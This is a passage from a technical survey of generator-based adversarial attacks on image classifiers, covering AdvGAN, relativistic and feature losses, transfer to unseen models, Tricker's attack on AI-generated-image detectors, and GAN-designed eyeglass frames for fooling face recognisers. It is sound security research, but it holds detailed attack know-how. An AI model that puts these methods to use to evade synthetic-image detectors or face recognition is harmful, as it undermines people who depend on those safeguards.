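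With a perturbation budget of 10 out of 255, this generator changed the predicted class for 80.8% of ImageNet photographs on VGG-16, 84.1% on VGG-19 and 98.3% on Inception v3. Poursaeed and colleagues also trained a universal version, whose generator takes one fixed random pattern as input instead of a photograph. Its rates on the same three networks were 83.7%, 80.1% and 82.7%. A generator that sees each photograph should do at least as well as the universal one, since it could output the same perturbation every time. It did slightly worse on VGG-16, so either training did not find a better solution or the generator could not represent one.

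### AdvGAN's three losses

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, kept the frozen classifier and added a discriminator. Their method, AdvGAN, has the objective

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathcal{L}_{adv}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{GAN}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{hinge}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the second and third terms. The first term rewards fooling the classifier. In the experiments, it is the gap between the highest score of any other class and the score of the target class $t$:

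$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} f(x+G(x))_i-f(x+G(x))_t,\;0\Big)$$

If another class scores 4 and the target scores 1, the loss is 3. Once the target scores highest, the loss is 0 and this term stops changing the generator.

The second term rewards fooling the discriminator. It is the ordinary GAN game, with perturbed photographs in place of samples made from random numbers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GAN}=\mathbb{E}_x\log D(x)+\mathbb{E}_x\log\big(1-D(x+G(x))\big)$$

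In practice Xiao and colleagues used a version with squared errors instead of logarithms because it trains more stably.

The third term penalises large perturbations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{hinge}=\mathbb{E}_x\max\big(0,\;\|G(x)\|_2-c\big)$$

With a bound $c$ of 0.3, a perturbation with a norm of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.2, and one with a norm of 0.25 incurs none. This norm combines the changes to all pixels, unlike the perturbation budget. Changing each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit by 0.3 gives a norm of 8.4, although the largest change is 0.3. For their comparisons, Xiao and colleagues also limited the largest change in every attack.

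In each training step, the generator receives a batch of images and outputs a perturbation for each. The algorithm then updates the discriminator's weights to better separate the original images from the perturbed ones. Next, the perturbed images pass through both the classifier and the discriminator. The algorithm computes the three losses and backpropagates through both networks to the generator, updating only the generator's weights. The classifier's weights stay fixed throughout training. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) notes that the discriminator appears only in the GAN term. Its update therefore does not depend on whether the attack worked.

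The attacker needs the classifier's weights to train the generator, but afterwards needs only the generator. Xiao and colleagues call this setting "semi-whitebox".

### AdvGAN's results and the MNIST challenge

Xiao and colleagues ran targeted attacks on three MNIST classifiers and two classifiers of small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. In the semi-whitebox setting, the attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time against one MNIST classifier and 99.3% of the time against Wide ResNet, one of the CIFAR-10 classifiers.

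They also attacked classifiers whose weights were hidden but which they could query. They trained a local copy to imitate the classifier's outputs, a technique called distillation, and attacked the copy. In the static version, the copy learns only from ordinary images. The dynamic version alternates between updating the generator and querying the classifier on the new adversarial examples, so the copy also learns from those outputs.

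| Victim | Success, static copy | Success, dynamic copy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The local copy had the same architecture as model C, which probably explains why the static version did best against that model. The dynamic figures do not measure transfer to an unseen model, because the victim's outputs guide the generator throughout training.

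AdvGAN also led a public contest to attack an MNIST classifier trained on adversarial examples to make it robust. The contest's GitHub page, *mnist challenge*, lists AdvGAN, submitted on 25 September 2017, first among the black-box attacks, with an accuracy of 92.76%. Accuracy here is the share of images the classifier still labelled correctly, so it was wrong on only 7.24% of images even under the winning attack. When Xiao and colleagues trained the generator using the published model's own weights, accuracy fell to 88.93%, compared with about 93.7% under PGD. The black-box ranking covers only attacks from 2017, because the organisers closed that contest on 15 October 2017. They have accepted no submissions of any kind since May 2022.

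*AdvGAN++* (2019), a successor to AdvGAN, feeds the classifier's internal features to the generator and claims higher success rates. Baluja and Fischer had earlier added such features to their networks' inputs on MNIST, but success rates changed little. At a middle setting of $\beta$, one network's success rate rose from 77.7% to 78.9% and another's fell from 84.1% to 81.4%.

### When a generator attack is a GAN

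*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced GANs as a generator and a discriminator trained against each other. AdvGAN fits this definition, but Adversarial Transformation Networks do not, because the classifier stays frozen and Baluja and Fischer mention a discriminator only as an idea for future work. Generative Adversarial Perturbations do not fit it either, despite the name. Poursaeed and colleagues tried adding a discriminator's loss, but got worse results and left it out.

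*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) uses the word "discriminator" for a pretrained network that stays frozen while the generator trains. No network learns to oppose the generator, so the method is not a GAN in the original sense.

*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) describes a method that fine-tunes a GAN to produce whole pictures, rather than perturbations, that a classifier mislabels. There is no original image to compare against, so people have to judge what each picture shows. Among the pictures that the classifier got wrong, human judges agreed with the intended true label 80% of the time after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, they agreed 66% of the time for untargeted attacks and 58% for targeted ones. In latent search, the attacker instead keeps a pretrained GAN fixed and optimises its input code for each image.

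"Generator attack" is therefore the broader term. Wang and colleagues likewise define "generation-based" attacks as those that train a generator, with or without a discriminator.

### What a trained discriminator adds

A discriminator compares perturbed inputs with real ones, so training against it should make the perturbed inputs look more realistic. The effect on the attack's success rate is harder to predict. Like Xiao and colleagues, two other groups retrained their attacks without the discriminator. *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition* (2021) describes an attack on a face recogniser, and *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (2020) describes an attack that generates film reviews.

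| Source | Task | Success with discriminator | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | MNIST digits | 98.3% | 91.1% |
| *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition* | Faces | 96% | 98% |
| *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* | Reviews, RT dataset | 90.2% | 94.1% |
| *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* | Reviews, IMDB dataset | 93.9% | 94.3% |

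Removing the discriminator lowered attack success on digits and slightly raised it on faces and reviews. The drop on digits is odd because the discriminator gives the generator an extra requirement to meet. The weights on the remaining loss terms may have suited the full objective better, but one comparison on MNIST is not enough to tell.

The discriminator had a much clearer effect on quality for the reviews. Without it, the share of valid adversarial texts fell from 75% to 15% on one dataset and from 73% to 12% on the other. The easiest way to get a positive review classified as negative is to insert a word such as "bad", but that makes the review negative, so the classification is correct. The discriminator discourages this by comparing the generated texts with real ones.

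For images, the perturbation budget already does much to keep the altered image looking like the original. *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack* (2021) argues that a discriminator may be redundant when perturbations are tiny. It also points out that a discriminator only makes images hard for a network to tell apart, and people may still see the difference. In the face experiment, results without the discriminator deteriorated quickly as the permitted change grew, which is consistent with the first argument.

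Xiao and colleagues showed 50 online workers pairs of original and AdvGAN-generated adversarial photographs. The workers picked the adversarial one as more realistic in 49.4% of 500 choices, about what guessing would give. No pixel value could change by more than 0.01, which is under 3 steps out of 255 if values run from 0 to 1. The test did not include images made without a discriminator, and viewers would probably have missed such a small change in those too.

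The discriminator's loss doesn't involve other classifiers, so there is little reason to expect the discriminator to improve transfer. AdvGAN uses one but reached success rates of only 10.3% and 13.3% on CIFAR-10 through a static copy. Poursaeed and colleagues trained a universal pattern on VGG-16 without a discriminator, and it fooled the closely related VGG-19 on 89.6% of images. These results don't isolate the discriminator's effect, because the datasets differ and a targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one. But they show that a discriminator is neither necessary nor sufficient for good transfer. Methods that aim for transfer usually change the fooling loss instead, for example with relativistic or feature losses.

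*SpoC* (2019) is a partial exception. It alters synthetic images so that forensic classifiers attribute them to a particular camera model. Without the discriminator, its success rate was 48.13% on one classifier and below 15% on three others, the worst result of any version tested. The attack succeeds by making an image resemble real photographs from the target camera, so the discriminator probably helps the generator learn the traces that the classifiers look for.

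### Tricker, an attack on detectors of synthetic images

In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) train a generator, Tricker, against detectors that separate AI-generated pictures from photographs. Such a detector does much the same job as a GAN's discriminator, but Tricker is not a GAN because the detector stays frozen while Tricker learns. Retraining the detector on Tricker's output after every update would make the pair a GAN.

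Tricker has about 8 million weights and a U-Net design, which compresses the image and then rebuilds it, with shortcut connections that preserve fine detail. It outputs a complete new image $\tilde{x}$ at 256 by 256 pixels. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=2\,D_{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})\big)+5\,\mathrm{RMSE}(x,\tilde{x})$$

Here $p$ is the detector's output and $q$ puts all the probability on "real", so the first term reduces to $-2\log p(\text{real}\mid\tilde{x})$. RMSE is the root-mean-square difference between the two images, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

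The balance between the terms shifts during training. Tricker's images ended up with an average RMSE of 5.74 on the 0–255 scale, which makes the second term about 0.11. If the detector gives "real" a probability of 0.5, the first term is 1.39, much larger than the second. At a probability of 0.99, the first term is only 0.02, and most of the remaining gain comes from improving the image. Awad and colleagues saw this pattern when training three U-Net designs. All three reached nearly 100% success by the third epoch (a pass through the training images), after which image quality continued to improve and was the main difference between the designs.

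They trained a separate Tricker on 4,000 images for each combination of four detectors and five image generators, and evaluated it on 2,000 others. The detectors recognised an average of 90.36% of synthetic images before the attack, and 0.71% when attacked by the Tricker trained on the same detector. MIG and MuMoDIG, two per-image gradient attacks designed for transfer, reduced the figure to 1.56% and 0.35% with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Tricker has no such budget, only the RMSE penalty, but its average RMSE equalled MuMoDIG's. Once trained, Tricker took about 13 milliseconds per image, while the gradient attacks took between 0.37 and 15.78 seconds.

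Tricker did worse on detectors it had not trained against. They still recognised 67.96% of its images on average, compared with 45.8% for MIG and 51.1% for MuMoDIG. Results varied widely between pairs of detectors. On pictures from image generators outside the training data, a Tricker trained against the detector RINE cut the recall of another detector, GramNet, to 6.20%. A Tricker trained against GramNet had no effect on RINE, which recognised 96.36% of the altered images, about the same as its 95.98% on unaltered ones.

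Tricker's changes also survived image processing less well, even when the detector was the one used in training. After the images were halved in size, the detectors recognised 24.67% of Tricker's images, but only 2.70% of MIG's and 1.46% of MuMoDIG's. After JPEG compression, they recognised 32.15%, 0.46% and 2.78% respectively. Compression alone reduced the detectors' average recall to 55.07%. About two thirds of that drop came from GramNet, whose recall fell from 93.54% to 0.48%.

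### How training fails

Training a generator and a discriminator together can be unstable. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* notes that alternating gradient updates can cycle. For example, suppose one player chooses $a$ to minimise $ab$ and the other chooses $b$ to maximise it, so the equilibrium is $a=b=0$. If they start at $(a,b)=(1,0)$ and take gradient steps of size 1, with $b$ moving first, their positions after each round are $(0,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,-1)$, $(1,-1)$ and then $(1,0)$ again. They never reach the equilibrium, even though every step that changes a player's value improves that player's objective.

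A frozen classifier removes this source of instability because the network the generator trains against no longer changes. In the face experiment, removing the discriminator allowed a learning rate ten times higher. Training can still fail. Baluja and Fischer trained two generator designs to output perturbations for ImageNet photographs, with four target classes. Success rates were between 43.2% and 85.6% for three of the targets, but 0.2% and 0.0% for "volcano", the class on which Baluja and Fischer had tuned the training settings. Networks that redrew the whole image reached 87.3% to 91.1% on the same target.

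A generator's perturbations may also vary very little from image to image. If one pattern fools the classifier on most images, the fooling loss doesn't reward variety. Baluja and Fischer's perturbation networks added nearly the same pattern to each photograph. One network, trained to make the classifier answer "soccer ball", put part of a ball in the lower-left corner of every picture.

*NAG* (2017) trains a generator that turns random inputs into different perturbations. Four of them, each added separately to the same photograph, produced four different wrong labels. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) explains that a diversity term in NAG's objective keeps training from settling on only a few effective perturbations.

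Targeted attacks may also need many generators. Baluja and Fischer trained one network for each of the ten target digits, and covering ImageNet the same way would take 1,000. Tricker has only one target class, "real", but Awad and colleagues still trained 20 models, one for each combination of detector and image generator. Some of these are probably unnecessary, because a Tricker trained on pictures from one image generator usually worked on pictures from the others. The detector D³ was an exception, and still detected 42.58% of BigGAN pictures when the attack had been trained on pictures from other image generators.

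## Why perturbations from a trained generator transfer to other models

Baluja and Fischer's generators added nearly the same pattern to every photograph. For an attacker who wants to fool unseen models, that sameness may help. The usual argument that generated perturbations should transfer has two premises:

1. A generator trained on many images cannot rely on the quirks of any one image, so it has to learn patterns that work across images.
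2. Patterns that work across images exploit features that different models share.

A generator can overfit its surrogate even when it trains on many inputs. Baluja and Fischer's networks trained on many digits, yet their output transferred poorly to other classifiers. Transfer may also be limited if models share features only when their architectures and training data are similar.

### What many images average out

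A simple model helps to separate the two kinds of overfitting. Suppose the most effective change to image $i$ on surrogate $m$ is a sum of three parts:

$$d_{i,m}=c+s_m+e_{i,m}$$

Here $c$ works on every model, $s_m$ exploits a weakness found only in surrogate $m$, and $e_{i,m}$ depends on the particular image. Averaging over $N$ unrelated images shrinks $e_{i,m}$ by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. If all three parts start at size 1, averaging over 10,000 images reduces $e_{i,m}$ to 0.01 but leaves $s_m$ at 1. Averaging over four unrelated surrogates would halve $s_m$.

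Real networks are not this simple, but two experiments fit the model. In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, Nakka and Salzmann (2021) trained three kinds of generator on varying numbers of ImageNet photographs. Transfer levelled off at about 5,000 of the 1.2 million available. Adding surrogates helped much more than adding photographs. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, a generator trained against VGG-19 made DenseNet-121, a network of a different design, return the chosen class for 45.8% of images. Training against four VGG networks raised this to 71.4%.

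More images therefore don't cure overfitting to the surrogate. Apart from adding surrogates, the main remedy is to change the loss.

### The relativistic loss

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, start from the observation that the ordinary loss ignores how the classifier responded to the clean image. Their attack, which later papers call CDA or CDTP, subtracts the clean scores first. Let $a_k$ be the classifier's score for class $k$ on the clean image and $a'_k$ its score on the perturbed one. Ordinary cross-entropy (CE) and relativistic cross-entropy (RCE) are

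$$CE=-\log\frac{e^{a'_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k}},\qquad RCE=-\log\frac{e^{a'_y-a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k-a_k}}$$

The generator maximises the loss while the classifier stays frozen. If the two fractions are $p'_y$ and $r_y$, the gradients with respect to the true class's score are $p'_y-1$ and $r_y-1$, so a fraction near 1 gives the generator almost no gradient to learn from.

The table works through a classifier with three classes, where the true class comes first. It gives gradients without their minus signs.

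| Image | Clean scores | Perturbed scores | CE | CE gradient | RCE | RCE gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confident, no change yet | 8, 2, 1 | 8, 2, 1 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1.10 | 0.667 |
| Classifier unsure, no change yet | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.41 | 0.335 | 1.10 | 0.667 |
| Confident, attack partly working | 8, 2, 1 | 5, 4, 1 | 0.33 | 0.279 | 5.13 | 0.994 |
| Confident, attack successful | 8, 2, 1 | 1, 6, 1 | 5.01 | 0.993 | 11.02 | 1.000 |

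Naseer and colleagues emphasise that the relativistic gradient is larger. In the top row it is about 200 times larger. But they trained with Adam, which rescales its updates, so a factor common to all images would largely cancel. The difference between the top two rows probably matters more. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the unsure image has about 100 times as much influence on the score gradient as the confident one, so the generator first learns from images that were already close to being misclassified. The relativistic loss gives both images the same weight at the start.

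A little algebra shows when the relativistic gradient is the larger one:

$$p'_y=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq y}e^{a'_k-a'_y}},\qquad r_y=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq y}e^{a'_k-a'_y}\,e^{a_y-a_k}}$$

If the classifier gives the clean image's true class the highest score, every extra factor $e^{a_y-a_k}$ exceeds 1, which makes $r_y$ smaller than $p'_y$ and the gradient larger. The gradient is not always larger for images that the classifier already gets wrong, although the paper claims it is. With clean scores of 0, 5 and 0 and no perturbation, the gradient is 0.993 under ordinary cross-entropy and 0.667 under the relativistic loss. The problem disappears if the attacker uses the classifier's own predictions as labels, which the method allows.

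Naseer and colleagues compared the losses by training generators on paintings to fool ResNet-152, then applying them to ImageNet photographs. The relativistic loss raised the fooling rate from 79.2% to 87.0% on VGG-16 and from 66.5% to 75.2% on DenseNet-121, with similar gains on two other models.

### Generators trained on paintings and comics

In the same paper, Naseer and colleagues examined whether the generator needs to be trained on photographs. They trained generators on about 80,000 paintings or 50,000 comics and tested them on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, with a perturbation budget of 10. When VGG-16 was the surrogate, the paintings generator fooled VGG-19 on 99.0% of photographs and ResNet-152 on 47.9%. The comics generator reached 99.6% and 58.2%, and one trained on ImageNet reached 99.4% and 52.6%. Training on photographs did help when ResNet-152 was the surrogate,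 where the ImageNet generator fooled VGG-16 on 95.4% of images, against 87.0% for paintings and 88.9% for comics.

These results strongly support premise 1, since a pattern learned from comics can hardly depend on the details of a photograph. They support premise 2 less strongly because, although the generator was not trained on the victim's kind of data, its surrogates, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, had learned from ImageNet.

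A stricter test used ChexNet, a network trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, as the surrogate. The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs for which each victim model's prediction changed, with random Gaussian noise for comparison.

| Budget | Victim | Noise | Paintings generator | Comics generator | X-ray generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | VGG-19 | 23.6% | 47.1% | 48.5% | 40.8% |
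| 10 | ResNet-50 | 18.1% | 31.5% | 33.7% | 22.0% |
| 10 | DenseNet-121 | 17.1% | 29.0% | 31.8% | 20.5% |
| 32 | VGG-19 | 61.1% | 87.1% | 87.9% | 88.1% |
| 32 | ResNet-50 | 47.2% | 69.1% | 71.9% | 62.2% |
| 32 | DenseNet-121 | 39.9% | 63.8% | 71.9% | 59.5% |

The paper's conclusion cites success rates of about 88% and 72% for attacks made without knowledge of the target model's data. Those rates were measured at a perturbation budget of 32, twice the usual 16. At that budget of 32, plain noise alone changes 40% to 61% of the predictions. At a budget of 10, the X-ray generator beat noise by only about 4 percentage points on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

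The DenseNet-121 victim was the least affected at a budget of 10, even though ChexNet is also a DenseNet-121. If a common architecture were enough for transfer, this victim should have been the most affected. It was also the least affected by noise, so it may simply be harder to attack, but the attack's gain over noise was still larger on VGG-19 than on DenseNet-121. This is good evidence that models share exploitable features largely because they learned from similar data.

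### Disrupting the middle layers

Nakka and Salzmann place the blame for poor transfer on the final layers, where a classifier turns features into class scores. Their attack, LTP, ignores the classifier's answer. It trains the generator to move the features at a middle layer $l$ as far as possible from where they were:

$$\max_G\;\big\|f_l(x)-f_l(x^{adv})\big\|_F^2$$

where $f_l$ is the table of features at that layer and the norm adds up the squared changes. The later layers then work from corrupted features and tend to return a wrong label.

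An attack on filters close to the surrogate's input, which respond to edges and colours, needs a large perturbation. An attack on filters close to the output, which respond to whole objects, works on the surrogate but transfers poorly. Middle filters respond to textures, and when Nakka and Salzmann generated images that strongly activate them, the images looked alike across networks. They also measured centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks represent the same images, and found it was typically above 0.75 between the layers they considered.

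They tested every combination of five ImageNet classifiers as surrogate and victim, on 5,000 photographs with a budget of 10. When the surrogate and victim were different networks, LTP fooled the victim 86.8% of the time on average, compared with 76.5% for CDA and 73.5% for Generative Adversarial Perturbations (GAP), the earlier method by Poursaeed and colleagues. Over all 25 combinations, LTP averaged 90.8% with generators trained on comics and 89.4% with generators trained on photographs, so photographs again brought no advantage. Chest X-rays did much worse. A generator trained on them against VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 41.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for photographs and 77.4% for comics.

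Similar features can't fully explain transfer. Centred kernel alignment gives the same similarity score whichever model is the surrogate, but transfer between VGG-16 and Inception v3 depends heavily on the direction. An LTP generator trained against Inception v3 fooled VGG-16 98.7% of the time, while one trained against VGG-16 fooled Inception v3 46.6% of the time. VGG-16 was fooled at least 96.1% of the time with every surrogate, so a high transfer rate may reflect a fragile victim as much as a good surrogate.

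### Matching the target class

Corrupting features is enough for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack has to give the image features that an unseen model will read as one particular class. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* describes a method, TTP, that trains a separate generator for each target class and compares its output with real photographs of that class:

$$\mathcal{L}=D_{KL}(P'\,\|\,Q)+D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P')$$

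$P'$ is a frozen network's output on perturbed images, rescaled to sum to 1, and $Q$ is its output on photographs of the target. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is 0 when the two match and grows as they differ more.

Suppose the target is "fire truck". For a real fire truck, the network gives probabilities of 0.80 for "fire truck", 0.15 for "tow truck" and 0.05 for everything else. For a perturbed image, it gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Ordinary cross-entropy on the target class is then only 0.02, which leaves little for training to reduce. The loss above is still 0.48, because real fire trucks look a little like tow trucks to the network and the perturbed image does not. Training therefore keeps changing the generator until its images resemble typical members of the class, which another model is more likely to recognise than an extreme case fitted to one classifier.

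TTP adds two more terms. One applies the same matching loss to images that the algorithm randomly rotates, crops, flips or recolours before the generator perturbs them. The other measures how alike the perturbed images and their transformed versions within a batch are in the network's features, and pulls that pattern of similarities towards the one found among real photographs of the target.

The main test used ten target classes, a perturbation budget of 16 and almost 50,000 validation photographs per target. The table gives the share of photographs that DenseNet-121 and ResNet-152 assigned to the target class.

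| Surrogate | Victim | GAP | CDA | TTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | 16.2% | 16.3% | 45.8% |
| VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | 5.9% | 5.7% | 27.2% |
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 71.7% | 73.6% | 81.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | 64.9% | 70.3% | 80.6% |

The relativistic loss added very little to GAP when VGG-19 was the surrogate, whereas TTP nearly tripled the success rate on DenseNet-121. In a separate test on a harder victim model, the matching loss alone more than doubled the success rates of GAP and CDA, and adding the transformed images raised them much further.

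The paper's description of TTP as independent of class boundaries is only partly true of the results in the table. When the frozen network is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the "features" that TTP matches are its 1,000 class scores, so the generator still learns from the classifier's label information. A cleaner test used MoCo, a network trained without labels, and TTP still transferred better than GAP and CDA did with a surrogate trained with labels. In both cases the attacker needs photographs of the target class, and the experiments used 1,300 per class.

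The same paper provides some of the best evidence on how much transfer depends on models sharing features. Its generators, trained against an ordinary ResNet-50, attacked other ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. The success rate was 87.4% against a network trained on a mixture of ordinary and stylised photographs, and 30.2% against one trained on stylised photographs alone. Stylising replaces a photograph's textures with those of a painting, so a network trained this way has to rely more on shape. The drop fits Nakka and Salzmann's view that these attacks work mainly through texture. Against networks trained with adversarial examples, the success rate fell from 45.4% to 0.6% as that training grew stronger.

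As Naseer and colleagues trained their generator, its perturbations transferred better to an ordinary network from epoch to epoch, but worse to an adversarially trained network of the same design. The generator was learning features that ordinary networks share and that adversarial training removes or suppresses.

Transfer also depends on architecture. TTP perturbations made on ResNet-152 transferred better to ResNet-50, which is closer to it in depth, than to ResNet-18, even though ResNet-18 is the weaker classifier. Perturbations also transferred better between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, which both have shortcut connections between layers, than from either model to VGG-19.

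### Surrogates that disagree

*Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) makes overfitting to the surrogate part of the objective. Its method, M3D, rests on a bound whose logic is easy to state in simplified form. If a victim $f$ does not assign an image to the target class $t$, then either the surrogate $h$ also fails to do so or the two models disagree. Hence

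$$\Pr\big(f(x^{adv})\neq t\big)\;\le\;\Pr\big(h(x^{adv})\neq t\big)+\sup_{h_1,h_2\in\mathcal{H}}\Pr\big(h_1(x^{adv})\neq h_2(x^{adv})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is a set of models that contains both $f$ and $h$, and the last term is the largest disagreement between any two of them. If the attack fails on the surrogate for 2% of images and no two models in the set disagree on more than 15%, it fails on the victim for at most 17%. Most generator attacks reduce only the surrogate's error. M3D also tries to reduce the disagreement.

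Checking every pair of models is impossible, so M3D trains two surrogates, which serve as its discriminators, to disagree as much as possible on the generated images. The generator learns to make both return the target class. Both surrogates must still classify ordinary images well, because otherwise they could disagree by giving random outputs. This setup is closer to GAN training than those of CDA, LTP and TTP, which use frozen networks, although M3D's discriminators do not judge whether an image is real. Because $s_m$ in the earlier sum keeps changing, the generator gains little by exploiting it.

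The bound covers only victim models inside $\mathcal{H}$. If $\mathcal{H}$ were broad enough to include vision transformers and adversarially trained networks, it would probably contain two models that disagree on most generated images, and the bound would then guarantee almost nothing. The computed sum is also only an estimate of the bound, because the disagreement found between two surrogates during training can't exceed the true maximum and may fall well below it.

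### One generator per neuron

Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, examined which features the middle-layer loss changed. They studied layer 18 of VGG-16, which has 512 channels, and call each channel a neuron. An LTP generator strongly disrupted one neuron, moderately disrupted a handful of others and left about 83% largely unaffected. The most disrupted neurons all responded to circular textures, and the generator added such textures to every image.

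The squared distance may encourage this, because shifting one neuron by 10 adds 100 to the loss, while shifting ten neurons by 3 each adds only 90. But BIA, another middle-layer attack, produced much the same circles using the angle between feature vectors instead, so the form of the loss is probably not the only cause. The attack's success depends on how much the victim model relies on that one texture.

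NAT trains a separate generator for each neuron $j$:

$$\max_{G_j}\;\big\|f_l^{\,j}(x)-f_l^{\,j}(G_j(x))\big\|_2^2$$

Training all 512 generators fully would have taken too much compute, so Nakka and Alahi first trained each one on about 3% of ImageNet's training set. This took 15 minutes per generator, or 128 hours in total if run one after another. They then ranked the generators by how well they fooled DenseNet-121 and trained the best 40 on the whole training set.

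They tested the result on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 41 victim architectures, with a budget of 10. Earlier papers in this line used at most five victims. Some victims were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Others combined this idea with convolution or used other efficient designs. The table gives average fooling rates. With several queries, the attacker sends the victim images from several generators, and the attack succeeds if any of them changes the answer.

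| Victims | Best earlier method | NAT, 1 query | NAT, 10 queries | NAT, 40 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 71.5% (LTP) | 84.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| 7 vision transformers | 18.9% (BIA) | 25.0% | 44.9% | 53.5% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 35.4% (LTP) | 53.6% | 74.1% | 79.1% |

Only the single-query column measures transfer in the strict sense, because an attacker who tries ten images has to see the victim model's outputs to know which one worked. The extra queries also help less than they would if the attempts were independent. Ten independent attempts with a 25% chance each would succeed at least once 94% of the time, and with a 20% chance each, 89% of the time. The rate for the transformers is only 44.9%, which means that the generators mostly succeed and fail on the same photographs.

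Perturbations still transfer poorly to transformers. On the standard vision transformer ViT-B/16, NAT's first generator changed 18.0% of predictions, slightly fewer than BIA's 19.2%. NAT attacks the surrogate one neuron at a time, which doesn't help much if the victim has no close counterpart to those neurons. Gradient-based attacks can have the same problem. I-FGSM examples that Wang and colleagues made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 36.5% of the time and a vision transformer 7.5% of the time.

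Nakka and Alahi also attacked nine classifiers trained on three fine-grained datasets of bird species, aircraft models and car models. Their average accuracy was 90.8% on clean images, 50.1% under LTP and 40.9% under a single NAT generator. FACL, a newer attack that works on image frequencies, reduced it to 44.1%. Using ten NAT generators reduced it to 18.0%, and using forty reduced it to 12.4%. However, a single NAT generator was less effective than LTP against the ResNet-50 that classified birds, where accuracy was 36.5% under NAT and 23.6% under LTP.

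### A victim that helped choose the neurons

The experiments use DenseNet-121 both to rank the 512 generators and as one of the 41 victim models, so its fooling rate of 91.0% is not a result on an unseen model. Without it, the average for the convolutional networks falls only slightly, from 84.0% to 83.6%.

The models behind the other 40 results were not used for the ranking, but it still affects how to interpret those results because it favoured generators whose effect had already transferred from VGG-16 to a second network. The attacker therefore needs VGG-16's weights and must be able to query another ImageNet classifier. LTP and BIA have a milder form of this requirement, since their designers used a held-out model to choose the layer.

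Nakka and Alahi repeated the selection using only VGG-16. With 40 queries, the fooling rates fell by about 2 points or less in each group of victims. That comparison is too lenient, because with 40 attempts the order of the generators doesn't matter and a few good ones can make up for many poor ones. Their detailed results allow a stricter comparison between the generators ranked first using each model, which are neuron 329 for VGG-16 and neuron 250 for DenseNet-121. Over all 41 victims, the average fooling rate is 56.4% for neuron 329, 60.6% for neuron 250 and about 46% for LTP. Access to DenseNet-121 thus accounts for roughly 4 of the 14 or 15 points by which NAT's first generator beats LTP.

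The choice of ranking model mattered more on the fine-grained datasets. After 40 queries, the victims' average accuracy was 14.6% when the neurons were selected using VGG-16, 13.6% with DenseNet-121 and 9.5% with ResNet-152. All nine victims on these datasets derive from the ResNet design, so the most effective ranking model was the one with the most similar architecture.

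## GANs that design printable patterns and objects

The perturbations of LTP, TTP and NAT cover a whole digital image, so they can't be printed and applied to a physical scene such as a street. A printable design has to be a patch, for example on a pair of glasses or a road sign. Patches optimised pixel by pixel tend to be garish. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups used GANs to produce designs that look more like ordinary objects.

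Some methods train a generator on the attack loss, as AdvGAN does. Others search the latent space of a GAN already trained to generate images of dogs or faces. This search starts afresh for each patch, so it is a per-image gradient attack even though a generator produces the patch.

### Eyeglass frames modelled on real ones

According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), the makers of the 2016 printed eyeglass frames later judged them too conspicuous. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) describes several attempts to define an inconspicuous frame by rules. The researchers gradually adjusted the colours of single-colour frames until the face recogniser failed. They also evolved symmetric and repeating patterns. These attempts had limited or no success. Requiring smooth colour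 changes made the attack more effective, but participants in a user study could tell the resulting frames from real eyeglasses.

They solved this by learning the appearance from examples. In an adversarial generative net (AGN), the generator turns a random vector into a frame design, and a discriminator compares the designs with pictures of real frames. The face recogniser provides a second training signal. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), the method has one loss for avoiding recognition and another for impersonating a chosen person.

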